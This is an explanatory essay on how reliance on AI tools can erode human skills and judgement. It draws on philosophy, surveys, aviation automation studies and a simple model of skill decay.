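# How AI can erode human abilities without superintelligence: deskilling and the outsourcing of thought

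## The argument and its premises

AI deskilling is the loss of human abilities when people let AI systems do the work that used to keep those abilities in practice. The abilities range from narrow ones, such as spelling, to broad ones, such as reasoning through a problem or deciding whom to trust. This worry differs from the better-known fear that an advanced AI could escape human control and kill or enslave people. In deskilling, the AI does what its users ask, often well, and any harm comes from the users losing their own abilities.

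Nir Eisikovits, of the Applied Ethics Center at UMass Boston, stated the claim most plainly in a 2023 essay, published first in The Conversation and then in Scientific American as *AI Is an Existential Threat*. He wrote that people are judgement-making creatures, who weigh particulars at work and at leisure to decide whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch. As they hand these decisions to algorithms, "the world won't end", but they gradually lose the capacity to decide for themselves, because the fewer judgements people make, the worse they are likely to become at making them. He also warned of related losses, as recommendation engines reduce chance discoveries and ChatGPT threatens the writing assignments universities use to teach critical thinking. He called the danger existential in the philosophical sense, meaning that it makes people's way of living poorer without ending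 the species.

Eisikovits cites no experiment for the central step. The step is also incomplete, because someone who gives up one kind of decision might get better at another, or might lose an ability that was never worth much. Stated in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Delegation: people hand tasks and decisions to AI.
2. Decay: abilities that people stop using weaken, and abilities that they never practise do not form.
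3. No compensation: the freed effort does not build other abilities of equal worth.
4. Value: the loss is a harm even if the AI stays available.

The conclusion is that AI can leave people less able, and worse off for it, without becoming superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. All four premises have to hold for the same ability in the same people. Proof that some doctors lose a skill gives the argument little support if those doctors gain a better one, and it doesn't support a claim about dating.

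### What would count as evidence

*Delegation* means handing a whole task or decision to an AI, as opposed to using it for one step. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a week in Lisbon and books whatever it suggests has delegated the holiday, but someone who only asks it which museums close on Mondays has not. The broader term is *cognitive offloading*, which means using an external aid, such as a note, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce the mental work of a task. A shopping list does this while leaving the decision about dinner to the shopper. Eisikovits fears for *judgement*, the weighing of particulars and reasons to reach a decision that no fixed rule settles, such as whether to lend money to a friend who was slow to repay it last time. A survey that only counts AI users gives the first premise weak support, because it doesn't distinguish delegation from other uses. Better evidence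 would come from records of how often people hand over entire tasks, and how often they accept the result without reworking it.

The decay premise covers two processes. *Deskilling* in the strict sense is the loss of a skill a person once had because a machine now does the work, as when an adult who used to spell well no longer can after years of autocorrect. *Never-skilling* is the failure to form a skill because a machine did the work during the years of learning, as with a child who has typed with autocorrect from the start. To show deskilling, a researcher has to measure unaided performance (how well a person does the task without the AI) before and after a period of use, and compare the change with that of similar people who did not use the AI, since skills also fade for other reasons. Never-skilling leaves no earlier level to measure, so the researcher has to compare the person with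 learners who practised without the AI. In both cases, good performance with the AI does not show that the skill is intact, because aided performance can improve while unaided performance declines.

Testing the third premise would require finding out what people do with the effort they save. A bookkeeper whose software does the arithmetic may become a better adviser to her clients, or she may just work shorter hours. Even complete data on this would not settle the premise, because there is no agreed way to weigh, for example, a worse memory for figures against a better sense of what a client needs.

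Measurement can test only part of the value premise. Failure rates and tests of human checkers are relevant if an ability matters because the AI may fail or because someone competent has to check its work. Only argument can support the claim that an ability matters as part of a good life.

### Imperfect tools and benevolent machines

"Without superintelligence" can mean two different things, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

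On the first reading, today's flawed software is enough. David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, took this view seven years before Eisikovits, in Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016). He feared "an aggressive App, imperfect and partial, that diminishes autonomy", not HAL, the thinking computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. His examples were a GPS app that replaces a sense of direction and a health tracker that chooses from the menu. He complained that these apps, unlike some older tools such as the abacus, do not train their users to do without them. On this reading, a tool only has to be good or convenient enough that people stop doing the task themselves.

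In *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can independently do a wide range of human tasks. This AGI has become much smarter than people and acts in humanity's best interests, but people still lose their autonomy.

Krook rests the case on four assumptions. The first is that people have free will and autonomy, and that no reward can adequately compensate for losing them. The second is that AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that as AI improves, people will outsource more of their decisions, until deciding for oneself becomes illogical because it only produces worse outcomes. The fourth is that once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to prefer machines and resist human decision-making. He calls the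 result a catch-22, in which a person can either insist on choosing and live worse, or submit and live well under someone else's direction.

Krook's model for this is conservatorship, in which a judge transfers a person's power to decide to a guardian. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, and even whether she could marry or have children. Krook argues that an AGI would put the whole human race in that position, with better justification, because it would in fact make better decisions than the people under its control.

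The analogy supports only part of his thesis. Krook himself points out that Spears was touring the world and choreographing dances at the time. She had lost authority over her life but kept abilities that most people never have. Krook also holds that people who outsource decisions will lose the capacity to make them, because skills are like muscles. This decay premise is not among his four assumptions. Conversely, a person with every legal freedom may no longer be able to plan a budget, so evidence of one kind of loss does not establish the other.

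Krook considers the reply that outsourcing is a good thing. He cites insurance data showing that Waymo's driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and some people have asked whether humans now have an obligation to stop driving. He answers that a car that will do anything to prevent harm might refuse to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party on a rainy Sunday night. He also sees no clear line that would keep medicine, flying or the law in human hands if people gave up driving.

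That answer shows that safety can reduce liberty, but not that the loss is always too great. To show that, Krook relies on his first assumption, which he defends by recalling that apologists for American slavery said the slaves were happy. The comparison is strained because enslaved people had not consented and could not leave, whereas someone who lets an app pick dinner can stop at any time. Krook's fourth assumption would remove this difference, since institutions that resist human decisions would make it hard to stop, but he supports it mainly by repeating the conservatorship analogy.

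Krook's argument is "without superintelligence" only in a loose sense, because the AGI he describes is superintelligent in all but name, though not hostile. His present-day examples, such as music and film recommendations, dating apps, and students who let ChatGPT draft their homework, belong to a more modest version of the argument, and the four premises require nothing more advanced than these.

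### What stronger AI changes

In 2023, Eisikovits also wanted to calm people's fears about AI. That May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He thought the comparison was absurd. He wrote that existing AI carried out specific tasks and did not make broad judgements. It was far from being able to work out the goals and subgoals needed to, for instance, shut down a city's traffic lights to get its user a restaurant table.

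AI progress has made that description out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated a time horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models then available. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, reached around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still improving fast and had become harder to measure. Completing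 a task of several hours requires breaking it into steps and recovering from mistakes.

The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Models still struggle more with work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

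None of this affects the erosion argument, because Eisikovits did not base it on the weakness of AI. He used that weakness to dismiss the catastrophe, and a reader can reject the dismissal and still accept the erosion argument. People can lose the habit of judging by relying on either a crude recommendation engine or a system that can complete a long project. Better AI does affect the strength of the premises, however. It gives people more reason to delegate, which supports the first premise, but it also improves what they get in return, which makes the fourth harder to defend. Because AI's progress is uneven, people who hand over judgement along with the checkable work will also give up practice at what AI still does worst.

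### How much people already hand over

In the United States, where the survey data are good, 53% of employees were using AI at work at least a few times a year as of August 2026, according to Gallup's tracker of workplace use, *Artificial Intelligence*. About a third (32%) used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. Daily use reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, and was between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries. Overall daily use has grown steadily from a low base. Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises* that 10% of employees were daily users a year earlier, and in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that the figure was 13% by February 2026.

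*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month. A third of all workers said they used it at least monthly and saved an hour or more a week. Only 9% said they saved eight hours or more, yet this group accounted for over half of all the hours saved. Hours saved are an imperfect measure of delegation, since a person can save time by doing one step faster. But it is hard to save a full working day each week without handing over whole pieces of work, so heavy delegation is probably limited to a fairly small group. Time savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority, so if the decay premise is true, its first effects at work should appear among well-paid professionals.

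Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing than before. Most of them reported no change in mental effort, which is some evidence against the claim that workers have stopped thinking. However, people do not always judge their own effort well, and effort on the job is different from ability without AI.

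Figures for private life are older. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reports a July 2025 poll in which 60% of American adults said they had at some point used AI to search for information. Forty percent had used it to generate ideas, 34% to write emails, 26% for shopping and 16% for companionship. Among adults under 30, at least half had used it for brainstorming. Most of this is mild cognitive offloading, and some respondents may have used AI in these ways only once.

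Students come closer to full delegation. Krook cites a study by Stojanov, Liu and Koh (2024) in which 23.1% of university students reported outsourcing the drafting of assignments and homework to ChatGPT. Students are also the people to whom never-skilling would apply, since assignments exist to give them practice.

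## Expanding judgement and replacing it

A student who asks ChatGPT to find holes in her argument and then rewrites the essay herself uses it very differently from one who hands in whatever it drafts. Krakauer's 2016 essay offers a way to start distinguishing these uses.

### Krakauer's two kinds of tool

Krakauer took the idea of a *cognitive artifact*, an object made to store, display or work on information, from the design researcher Donald Norman. In Nautilus, Krakauer divided these objects into two kinds. The abacus, the slide rule and the map are *complementary*, because practised users absorb how they work and can eventually do without them. Expert abacus users calculate on imagined beads, and cartographers memorise their maps. The mechanical calculator, GPS and the machine-learning systems behind apps are *competitive*. They make people more effective, but someone who loses them is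 no better at the task than before they had them. He called the complementary tools teachers and the competitive ones serfs.

Krakauer was harshest about recommender systems, which he compared to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, a food so sweet that the sailors who ate it stopped wanting to go home. He grouped them with calculators, although someone who watches whatever comes up next has stopped choosing, which is different from lacking the technique to multiply without a machine.

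The philosopher John Danaher made the definitions more precise in a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A complementary artifact improves people's performance of a mental task, and once they have mastered the artifact, they can do the task about as well with a mental equivalent. A competitive artifact improves performance only while people have it. Without it, they are no better at the task than they were before using it, and may be worse. Krakauer's definition had not mentioned this possible decline, which the decay premise depends on.

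Danaher attributes the difference between an abacus and a calculator to what the user can see. An abacus user carries out the procedure by moving the beads and, with enough repetition, can do it in imagination, while a calculator user only presses keys and reads the answer. Cardiff University's *Digital Technology and Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) calls taking a task back into the head "cognitive reloading", and gives the example of people who learn to add on paper and later picture the columns. On this account, apps and search engines rarely allow reloading because their users don't know the algorithms. Reloading also takes concentration, which some of the same technology may be weakening.

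Opacity can't be the whole explanation, though. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), point out that someone who reads a machine translation can pick up elegant solutions from it without knowing how the program found them. Another user might hand over a whole text and never look at the original, while a third might leave the easy passages to the machine, translate the hard ones themselves and correct the rest. The same program can therefore fall on either side of Krakauer's distinction, depending on how someone uses it.

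Danaher had two objections of his own. He suspected that tools lie along a spectrum, from those that improve people's own abilities to those that take over from them. He also thought that Krakauer's complementary tools were like training wheels, which a competent rider takes off, and that his notepad therefore didn't fit Krakauer's distinction. He can think without pen and paper, but much less well, and the notepad doesn't do his thinking for him. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a school of philosophers who hold that a tool can enrich thinking by doing something the brain doesn't do, so there is no reason to expect its user to outgrow it.

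Even the calculator may not belong among the tools that replace a skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use improved students' calculation and problem solving. In class, a teacher decides when students use calculators. An adult who uses one for every sum may fare differently, so the effect on skill can't be judged from the device alone.

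### Measuring what the user keeps

A better test is to take the tool away from people who have used it and compare their performance with that of similar people who never had it.

Suppose Ana, who is learning to translate business letters from Spanish, scores 50 out of 100. She works with an AI translator for six months and then scores 85 with its help. Ben also starts at 50, translates without AI for the same six months, and reaches 60. An examiner then tests Ana without the AI, which could have any of three results.

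| Effect on Ana's ability | Ana with the AI | Ana without it | Ben, who never had it | Ana's unaided score minus Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gained | 85 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Unchanged | 85 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Lost | 85 | 45 | 60 | −15 |

If Ana scores 70, she has learned more from the machine's translations than Ben did from his own attempts. If she scores 60, the tool has made no difference to her ability. If she scores 45, she is worse than Ben and worse than she used to be, which is deskilling. The letters she writes with the AI are equally good in all three cases.

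Ana's score of 55 is higher than when she started, but Ben improved by twice as much in the same time, so Ana missed out on some of the skill she would otherwise have acquired. By Krakauer's standard, which compares people with how they began, the translator has taught her something. Her loss is visible only when she is compared with Ben.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of a *cognitive extender* covers both the unchanged and the lost results. They define it as an outside aid so closely tied to a person's thinking that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" without it. The translator's positive effect is 25 points, because it raises Ana's score to 85 from the 60 she would have reached on her own. Without it, she loses exactly those 25 points if she falls back to 60, but 40 points if she falls to 45, a loss they call atrophy.

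The result also depends on what Ben was doing. If Ana would otherwise have done no translating, the fair comparison is with someone whose Spanish had declined from lack of practice, perhaps to 40, and her 45 is then a small gain. Ben might also just be good at languages, so researchers compare groups rather than individuals, as Bastani and colleagues did with high-school students who practised maths with a chatbot and then sat an exam without it.

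### Keeping the skill and giving up the decision

In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Aja Huang, who worked for AlphaGo's maker, DeepMind, sat at the board and placed the program's stones. Huang was a strong amateur player but chose none of the moves, though a test of his unaided play after the match would probably have shown no loss of skill.

That did Huang no harm, because relaying the moves was his job. A loan officer who approves whatever her software recommends might be in the same position for years. She may still be able to assess applications as well as ever, at least at first, but the bank's customers no longer benefit from her judgement. This worried Eisikovits as much as the loss of skill did.

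The *ability question*, which compares Ana with Ben, therefore needs a *judgement question* beside it: who sets the aim, weighs the reasons and can reject the answer? Being able to reject an answer is little use to someone who can't recognise a bad one, or whose manager gives her thirty seconds per case. So a person who loses enough ability will eventually lose her part in the judgement too, even if she still signs the form.

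*Expanding use* of AI improves results while the person keeps or gains ability and still makes the judgement. *Replacing use* improves results while the person's ability, or their part in the judgement, shrinks. Many uses fall between the two. *Doom Researching* (2026) gives the example of academic research. A researcher who has an AI find a reference or convert a unit keeps all of the intellectual judgement. If she has it summarise the literature, she gives up the work of reading and synthesis. If she asks it which questions matter and what to conclude, she gives up most of what made the research hers.

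Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, propose a division of labour in which people still set goals, make value judgements and interpret context, while AI finds patterns and combines large amounts of information. They think the danger lies in delegating without such a division. But the division is hard to maintain in practice, because a summary of forty papers reflects someone's view of what was important in them, and a reader who sees only the summary can't easily tell what it left out.

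### Some hard cases

Depending on a tool is not enough to show that anything has gone wrong. A short-sighted woman who takes off her glasses after ten years sees no better than before she got them, so by Krakauer's wording the glasses would be competitive, if they counted as cognitive artifacts at all. But she also sees about as well as she would have if she had never worn them, and they make no decisions for her. Her use of them is therefore the expanding kind, even though she can't drive without them.

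GPS does worse on the ability question. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users had poorer spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, although this correlation can't establish that GPS was the cause. The judgement question is harder to answer because it depends on which decision matters. A driver visiting her sister has chosen where to go, and she can ignore the app and take the coast road. She no longer weighs one route against another, but that matters little for her. It would matter more for a mountain guide, because finding the way is a large part of the job.

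Human research assistants raise many of the same worries as chatbots, and academics have long dealt with those worries. A historian who sends an assistant to the archive may get worse at reading old handwriting. The book's judgements are still hers if she chooses the question and argues with what he brings back, but they are largely his if he selects the documents and she polishes his notes. The assistant does learn to read the handwriting, so the skill passes to another person, whereas no one learns it when a chatbot transcribes the same letters.

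Many clients of financial advisers never learned to build a portfolio, so they have no skill to lose, but they may still leave most of the judgement to the adviser. A client can say that she wants to retire at 62 and couldn't bear to lose a third of her savings. The adviser then weighs one against the other. She can refuse his plan, but if she can't follow his reasons, she has little basis for deciding except whether she trusts him. An adviser who explains the trade-offs leaves more of the decision with her and might help her make the next one better.

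A chatbot that criticises a draft usually does well on both questions. The writer has already worked out what to say and why, and she can see which objections miss the point because she knows what she meant. But she has to sift the criticism, because if she pastes in every suggested change, the chatbot will have written the essay after a few rounds. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, similarly hold that generative AI can make students passive or active learners, and they see a risk that it will reduce how much students think.

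When a chatbot writes a draft from the start, its user only chooses the topic and accepts or rejects the result. To judge the draft well, she would have to work out what she thinks, which is the step she skipped. The chatbot may also shape what she is trying to say. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins its title term for cases, such as drawing and writing, in which a generative tool becomes part of a person's intention while she is still forming it. Someone who asks for "something about housing" and likes the result may only then acquire the opinion it expresses. By contrast, a solicitor who has written a thousand letters about late rent can let a chatbot write the next one and quickly spot a mistake. She loses no skill by doing this for a week, though she may if she does it for years.

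The two questions don't cover one sort of case. Danaher describes the philosopher Evan Selinger's view that some activities are valuable partly because a person is consciously present and performing them. If a man automates his loving messages to his wife, she would have reason to mind, even though he could still write them himself and can switch the app off whenever he likes.

### Automation and augmentation

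Economists make a similar-sounding distinction between *automation* and *augmentation*. Roughly, automation means that a machine takes over a worker's task, and augmentation means that it makes the worker more productive. The idea of augmentation goes back to the early 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart imagined computers that would support and expand human abilities in real time, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold recount.

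Researchers who build on Engelbart's ideas tend to have in mind something close to Krakauer's complementary tools. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* (2019) quotes the researchers Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who want computers to change "the operations and representations we use to think" instead of doing the thinking. People who master Photoshop, for example, also learn principles of image manipulation.

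The economists' version of augmentation concerns output, pay and jobs while the machine is running, and doesn't require the user to learn anything. By that measure, Ana is augmented whether she scores 70 or 45 without the machine. So a use of AI can count as augmentation and still replace the user's judgement. Automation can also leave abilities intact. Software that types up a doctor's notes automates a task, but she can still type and she still makes the diagnosis.

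The two distinctions may be linked over time. Gutoreva and colleagues cite evidence that AI raises productivity by complementing human judgement only when workers can tell where it helps and where it falls short. If Ana's Spanish gets bad enough, she will stop noticing the translator's mistakes, and her aided score could start to fall as well. A study that measured her productivity after six months would have been too early to detect that decline.

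### If the tool is part of the mind

The ability question assumes that what people can do alone is worth measuring. A well-known theory in the philosophy of mind casts doubt on this assumption. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking sometimes happens partly outside the head. They held that a process in the world counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head, which philosophers call the parity principle. They pointed to players of the video game Tetris, who can rotate a falling shape in about 300 milliseconds with a button or about 1,000 milliseconds in their imagination. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit.

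Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he carries everywhere. He wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to see it too, and she remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They think the case is clear because Otto rarely acts without the notebook, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds there. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure that this is necessary for belief.

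Clark applied the theory to generative AI in a 2025 paper. According to *Doom Researching*, he argued that AI systems can in principle become parts of a person's thinking, and that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep outside help from degrading their minds. The theory can also be taken further than this fairly cautious position. If the translator is part of Ana's mind, testing her without it is like testing Inga after an operation on her memory. Clark and Chalmers compare removing the external part to removing part of the brain. On this view, Ana's true score is 85, her 45 without the translator measures her in an injured state, and she has lost nothing by using AI.

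One objection is that AI is not reliable enough to count as part of a person's mind. New Scientist reports that Clark himself worries about power cuts and cyberattacks that would cut people off from online AI. A defender can answer that brains fail too, as Clark and Chalmers note, when people sleep or drink. But one person's hangover doesn't impair anyone else's mind, whereas an outage at a large AI company affects millions of people at once, including those who might have helped each other.

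Reliability also means getting things right. Otto doesn't check his notebook's facts, but Margondai and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a language model that way, since its wrong answers often sound confident. A chatbot that someone uses well is therefore "consulted, not extended". This is a problem for the objection. If Ana checks the translator's work, the translator doesn't meet Clark and Chalmers's condition of automatic trust, and she needs her own Spanish to do the checking. If she accepts everything, the translator may qualify as part of her mind, but only because she has stopped judging its output. A defender could drop the condition, as Hernández-Orallo and Vold's looser idea of an extender allows, but they list atrophy among the risks of such tools.

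Ownership is another problem. Otto owns his notebook and wrote it himself, but a company can change or withdraw a chatbot overnight. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that if a system is part of how someone thinks, restricting it also restricts the conditions of her thinking, and so needs a proportionate justification. Clark and Chalmers had already suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. The theory therefore makes dependence on a company look more worrying. Hernández-Orallo and Vold add that the pursuit of profit could lead companies to design tools that people come to rely on faster than they learn from them. The problem of ownership is less serious for an open model that someone runs on her own computer, because no company can alter it.

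The notebook also stores only what Otto puts into it. He decides to see the exhibition and looks up the address. A chatbot can recommend an exhibition and give reasons for the choice. Gutoreva and colleagues think generative AI is different in kind from earlier aids because it generates explanations and evaluates alternatives. A defender of the extended mind can appeal to the parity principle, since weighing reasons would count as thinking if it happened in Otto's head. But the principle doesn't establish that the thinking is his. A minister who reads out a speech by her staff may agree with every word without having reasoned her way to any of it. Tools that supply reasons may also weaken their users more than tools that store facts, but Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with limited evidence so far.

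It may also matter who starts the process. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built a chatbot called Digital Andy that answers questions using a database of 58 of Clark's publications. Otto opens his notebook when he wants to know something, whereas a separate app searches the database for Digital Andy's language model and inserts the relevant passages into its prompt. The three philosophers asked whether this counts against calling the model an extended system. A person whose phone offers advice she never asked for is more like Digital Andy than Otto in this respect.

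Even if a chatbot can be part of someone's mind, she may still have lost something by relying on it. Smart and colleagues imagine that Inga, whose memory works well, starts to rely on a notebook as Otto does. They see no reason to call her use of it less extended than his. The notebook would be part of her mind whether her memory for addresses stayed sharp or faded over the years. Otto had already lost his memory to illness when he began using his notebook to make up for some of that loss. If Inga's memory fades because she stopped using it, she has given up an ability that worked, and she will miss it whenever she doesn't have the notebook with her, such as in the shower.

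## How an ability weakens when a machine does the work

If Inga's memory for addresses fades after she starts using a notebook, the most likely cause is lack of practice. People can also lose ability because they learn less from the work they still do, stop checking the machine, or misjudge what they could do alone. Researchers have good evidence for some of these processes, much of it older than ChatGPT, but have only proposed others.

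### Forgetting without practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial operators who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. They then need manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. *AI and the ironies of automation* extends this point to people who check the output of language models. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) points out a similar problem in armies, where soldiers have to be ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

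Some skills last longer than others without practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, kept them from flying for four months, then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and doing calculations in their heads. Since the researchers knew how well the pilots flew before the break, this is fairly direct evidence of forgetting.

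Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automatic systems. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator and turned off parts of the automation. The pilots first flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. They left their assigned course only once in 48 assignments and missed 15% of their speed assignments, compared with 8% on autopilot. They did well considering that only two of the 16 still practised this skill even sometimes.

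Their navigation was much worse. All 16 had once trained to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Without the flight computer, seven pilots misjudged by at least two nautical miles the point at which they had to break off the landing. Six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment. They made these errors because they didn't consult the chart often enough to work out where they were and what they had to do next.

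Casner and colleagues had no scores from earlier in these pilots' careers and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so their results can't prove that automation caused the errors. Navigation may also be harder than steering, even for well-practised pilots. But the pattern is the same as in the 1971 experiment, which makes forgetting a plausible explanation.

The evidence on GPS is weaker, because people who are bad at remembering places have more reason to use it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites better evidence about practice. The posterior hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, is larger in London taxi drivers, who memorise the city's streets, than in bus drivers on fixed routes. It grows in trainees who qualify but not in those who fail. This suggests that intensive practice builds the ability, but it doesn't show how fast a qualified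 driver would lose it after switching to GPS.

### A worked example

A small model can show how practice and forgetting combine. Its numbers are invented and describe no real skill. Let S be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and let u be the share of tasks she does unaided. Each week her skill changes by

0.10u(1 − S) − 0.02(1 − u)S

The first part is practice. She improves more when she does more tasks herself and when she has more left to learn. The second part is forgetting, which increases with the share of tasks she delegates and with the skill she has to lose. Her skill settles where the two parts are equal, at a resting level of

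0.10u / (0.10u + 0.02(1 − u))

The table follows an expert who starts at 1 and a novice who starts at 0.

| Share of tasks done unaided | Resting level | Expert after a year | Novice after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| A fifth | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A tenth | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

An expert who delegates half her work loses little skill. If she then delegates nine tenths of it, the additional loss is nearly three times as large as the first. So we couldn't infer much about heavy use of AI from a finding that moderate use does no harm.

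The expert who keeps only a tenth of her tasks loses less than 0.02 of her ability score in the first week, which she would hardly notice. After four weeks her score is still 0.93. It falls halfway to its resting level, to 0.68, in about 24 weeks. A one-month study with an imprecise test could easily miss this decline.

A novice who does a tenth of her tasks unaided improves every week but reaches only 0.28 by the end of the year, while a novice who does half her tasks unaided reaches 0.80. This is called never-skilling, and as with Ana's score of 55, the loss is visible only through comparison.

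The expert and the novice who delegate heavily both approach a skill level of 0.36, the expert by declining and the novice by improving. For the first year or two, a firm that employs both would still have someone who is clearly better than the newcomers and can correct them. That advantage shrinks as the expert's skill declines, and ends if she retires.

The model's estimate of recovery is optimistic. If the expert fell all the way to 0.36 and then went back to doing everything herself, she would need less than seven weeks to regain half of what she had lost. Recovery is this fast only because the invented learning rate is five times the forgetting rate. The model also assumes, not quite correctly, that every unaided task is equally good practice and that delegated tasks teach nothing.

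### The effort that makes learning last

People remember information better when they have produced it themselves, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. Someone who has to complete the pair "hot – c___" is more likely to remember "cold" later than someone who reads both words. Elizabeth and Robert Bjork use the term *desirable difficulties* for conditions that make practice slower and more awkward but make the learning last longer, such as spreading study over several days or trying to recall a page instead of rereading it.

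Randomised experiments support both ideas, so the effects are causal, although many of the experiments used simple material such as word lists. Difficulty also helps only when it is within the learner's reach. A student who spends an hour stuck on a problem far beyond her may learn less than one who gets a hint after ten minutes.

A chatbot that supplies complete solutions removes the difficulty that helps a student learn along with the difficulty that doesn't. The student follows each step and feels that she has understood the solution, but she hasn't had to decide what to try. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained from them.

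In the small model, a person practises by attempting the task, regardless of who or what produces the final version. A programmer who writes her own solution, compares it with the AI's and submits the AI's has still practised, while one who asks for the answer and types it out by hand has practised very little.

### Watching instead of doing

People who no longer perform a task might keep their skill by following the machine closely. Airlines expect this of pilots. When the flight computer calculates where to begin a descent, for example, the crew is supposed to make its own rough calculation.

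Few people can keep checking a machine's work carefully. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) credits Bainbridge with observing that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at. *Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a system less carefully as one comes to rely on it. Parasuraman and Riley, who reviewed research on how people use and misuse automation, held that overreliance can lead people to monitor poorly and make biased decisions. They listed the machine's reliability among the things that affect monitoring. A machine that is almost always right makes it harder to stay in practice by checking, because checking rarely turns up an error.

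Casner and colleagues measured how often pilots' minds wandered by asking them, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. On autopilot, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 12% when they steered by the flight director and 7% with neither aid. The experimenters controlled the automation and tested the same pilots with and without it, so the automation very probably caused the difference.

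The link between daydreaming and lost skill is only a correlation. Pilots who daydreamed more made more navigation errors, and daydreaming accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight, but the pilots might simply be more distractible. Either way, the result conflicts with the intent of cockpit automation's designers, who wanted to give pilots more time to follow the flight.

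In an office, the loss of a skill may go unnoticed until the machine is gone. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm whose accountants had come to rely on automation. When the firm removed the system, its employees could no longer perform core accounting tasks, according to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*. An earlier paper by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) appears to describe the same case. The software handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, and had seemed to work well until managers discontinued it.

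Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the erosion as a loop. Reliance on the software made both the accountants and the organisation complacent. The accountants became less aware of what the software was doing, checked its output less carefully and made less effort to maintain their skills. As they lost skill, they had to rely on the software even more. The case is valuable because removing the system exposed a lack of ability that ordinary work had hidden. But it is one case without a comparison group, so it can't show how common such losses are or how much of this one the software caused. Other factors, such as staff turnover, could have had a similar effect.

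### Accepting a fluent answer

A chatbot gives reasons with its answer, which can make checking seem unnecessary. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it *cognitive surrender* when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and lets its judgement replace their own. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which the person keeps control of the reasoning.

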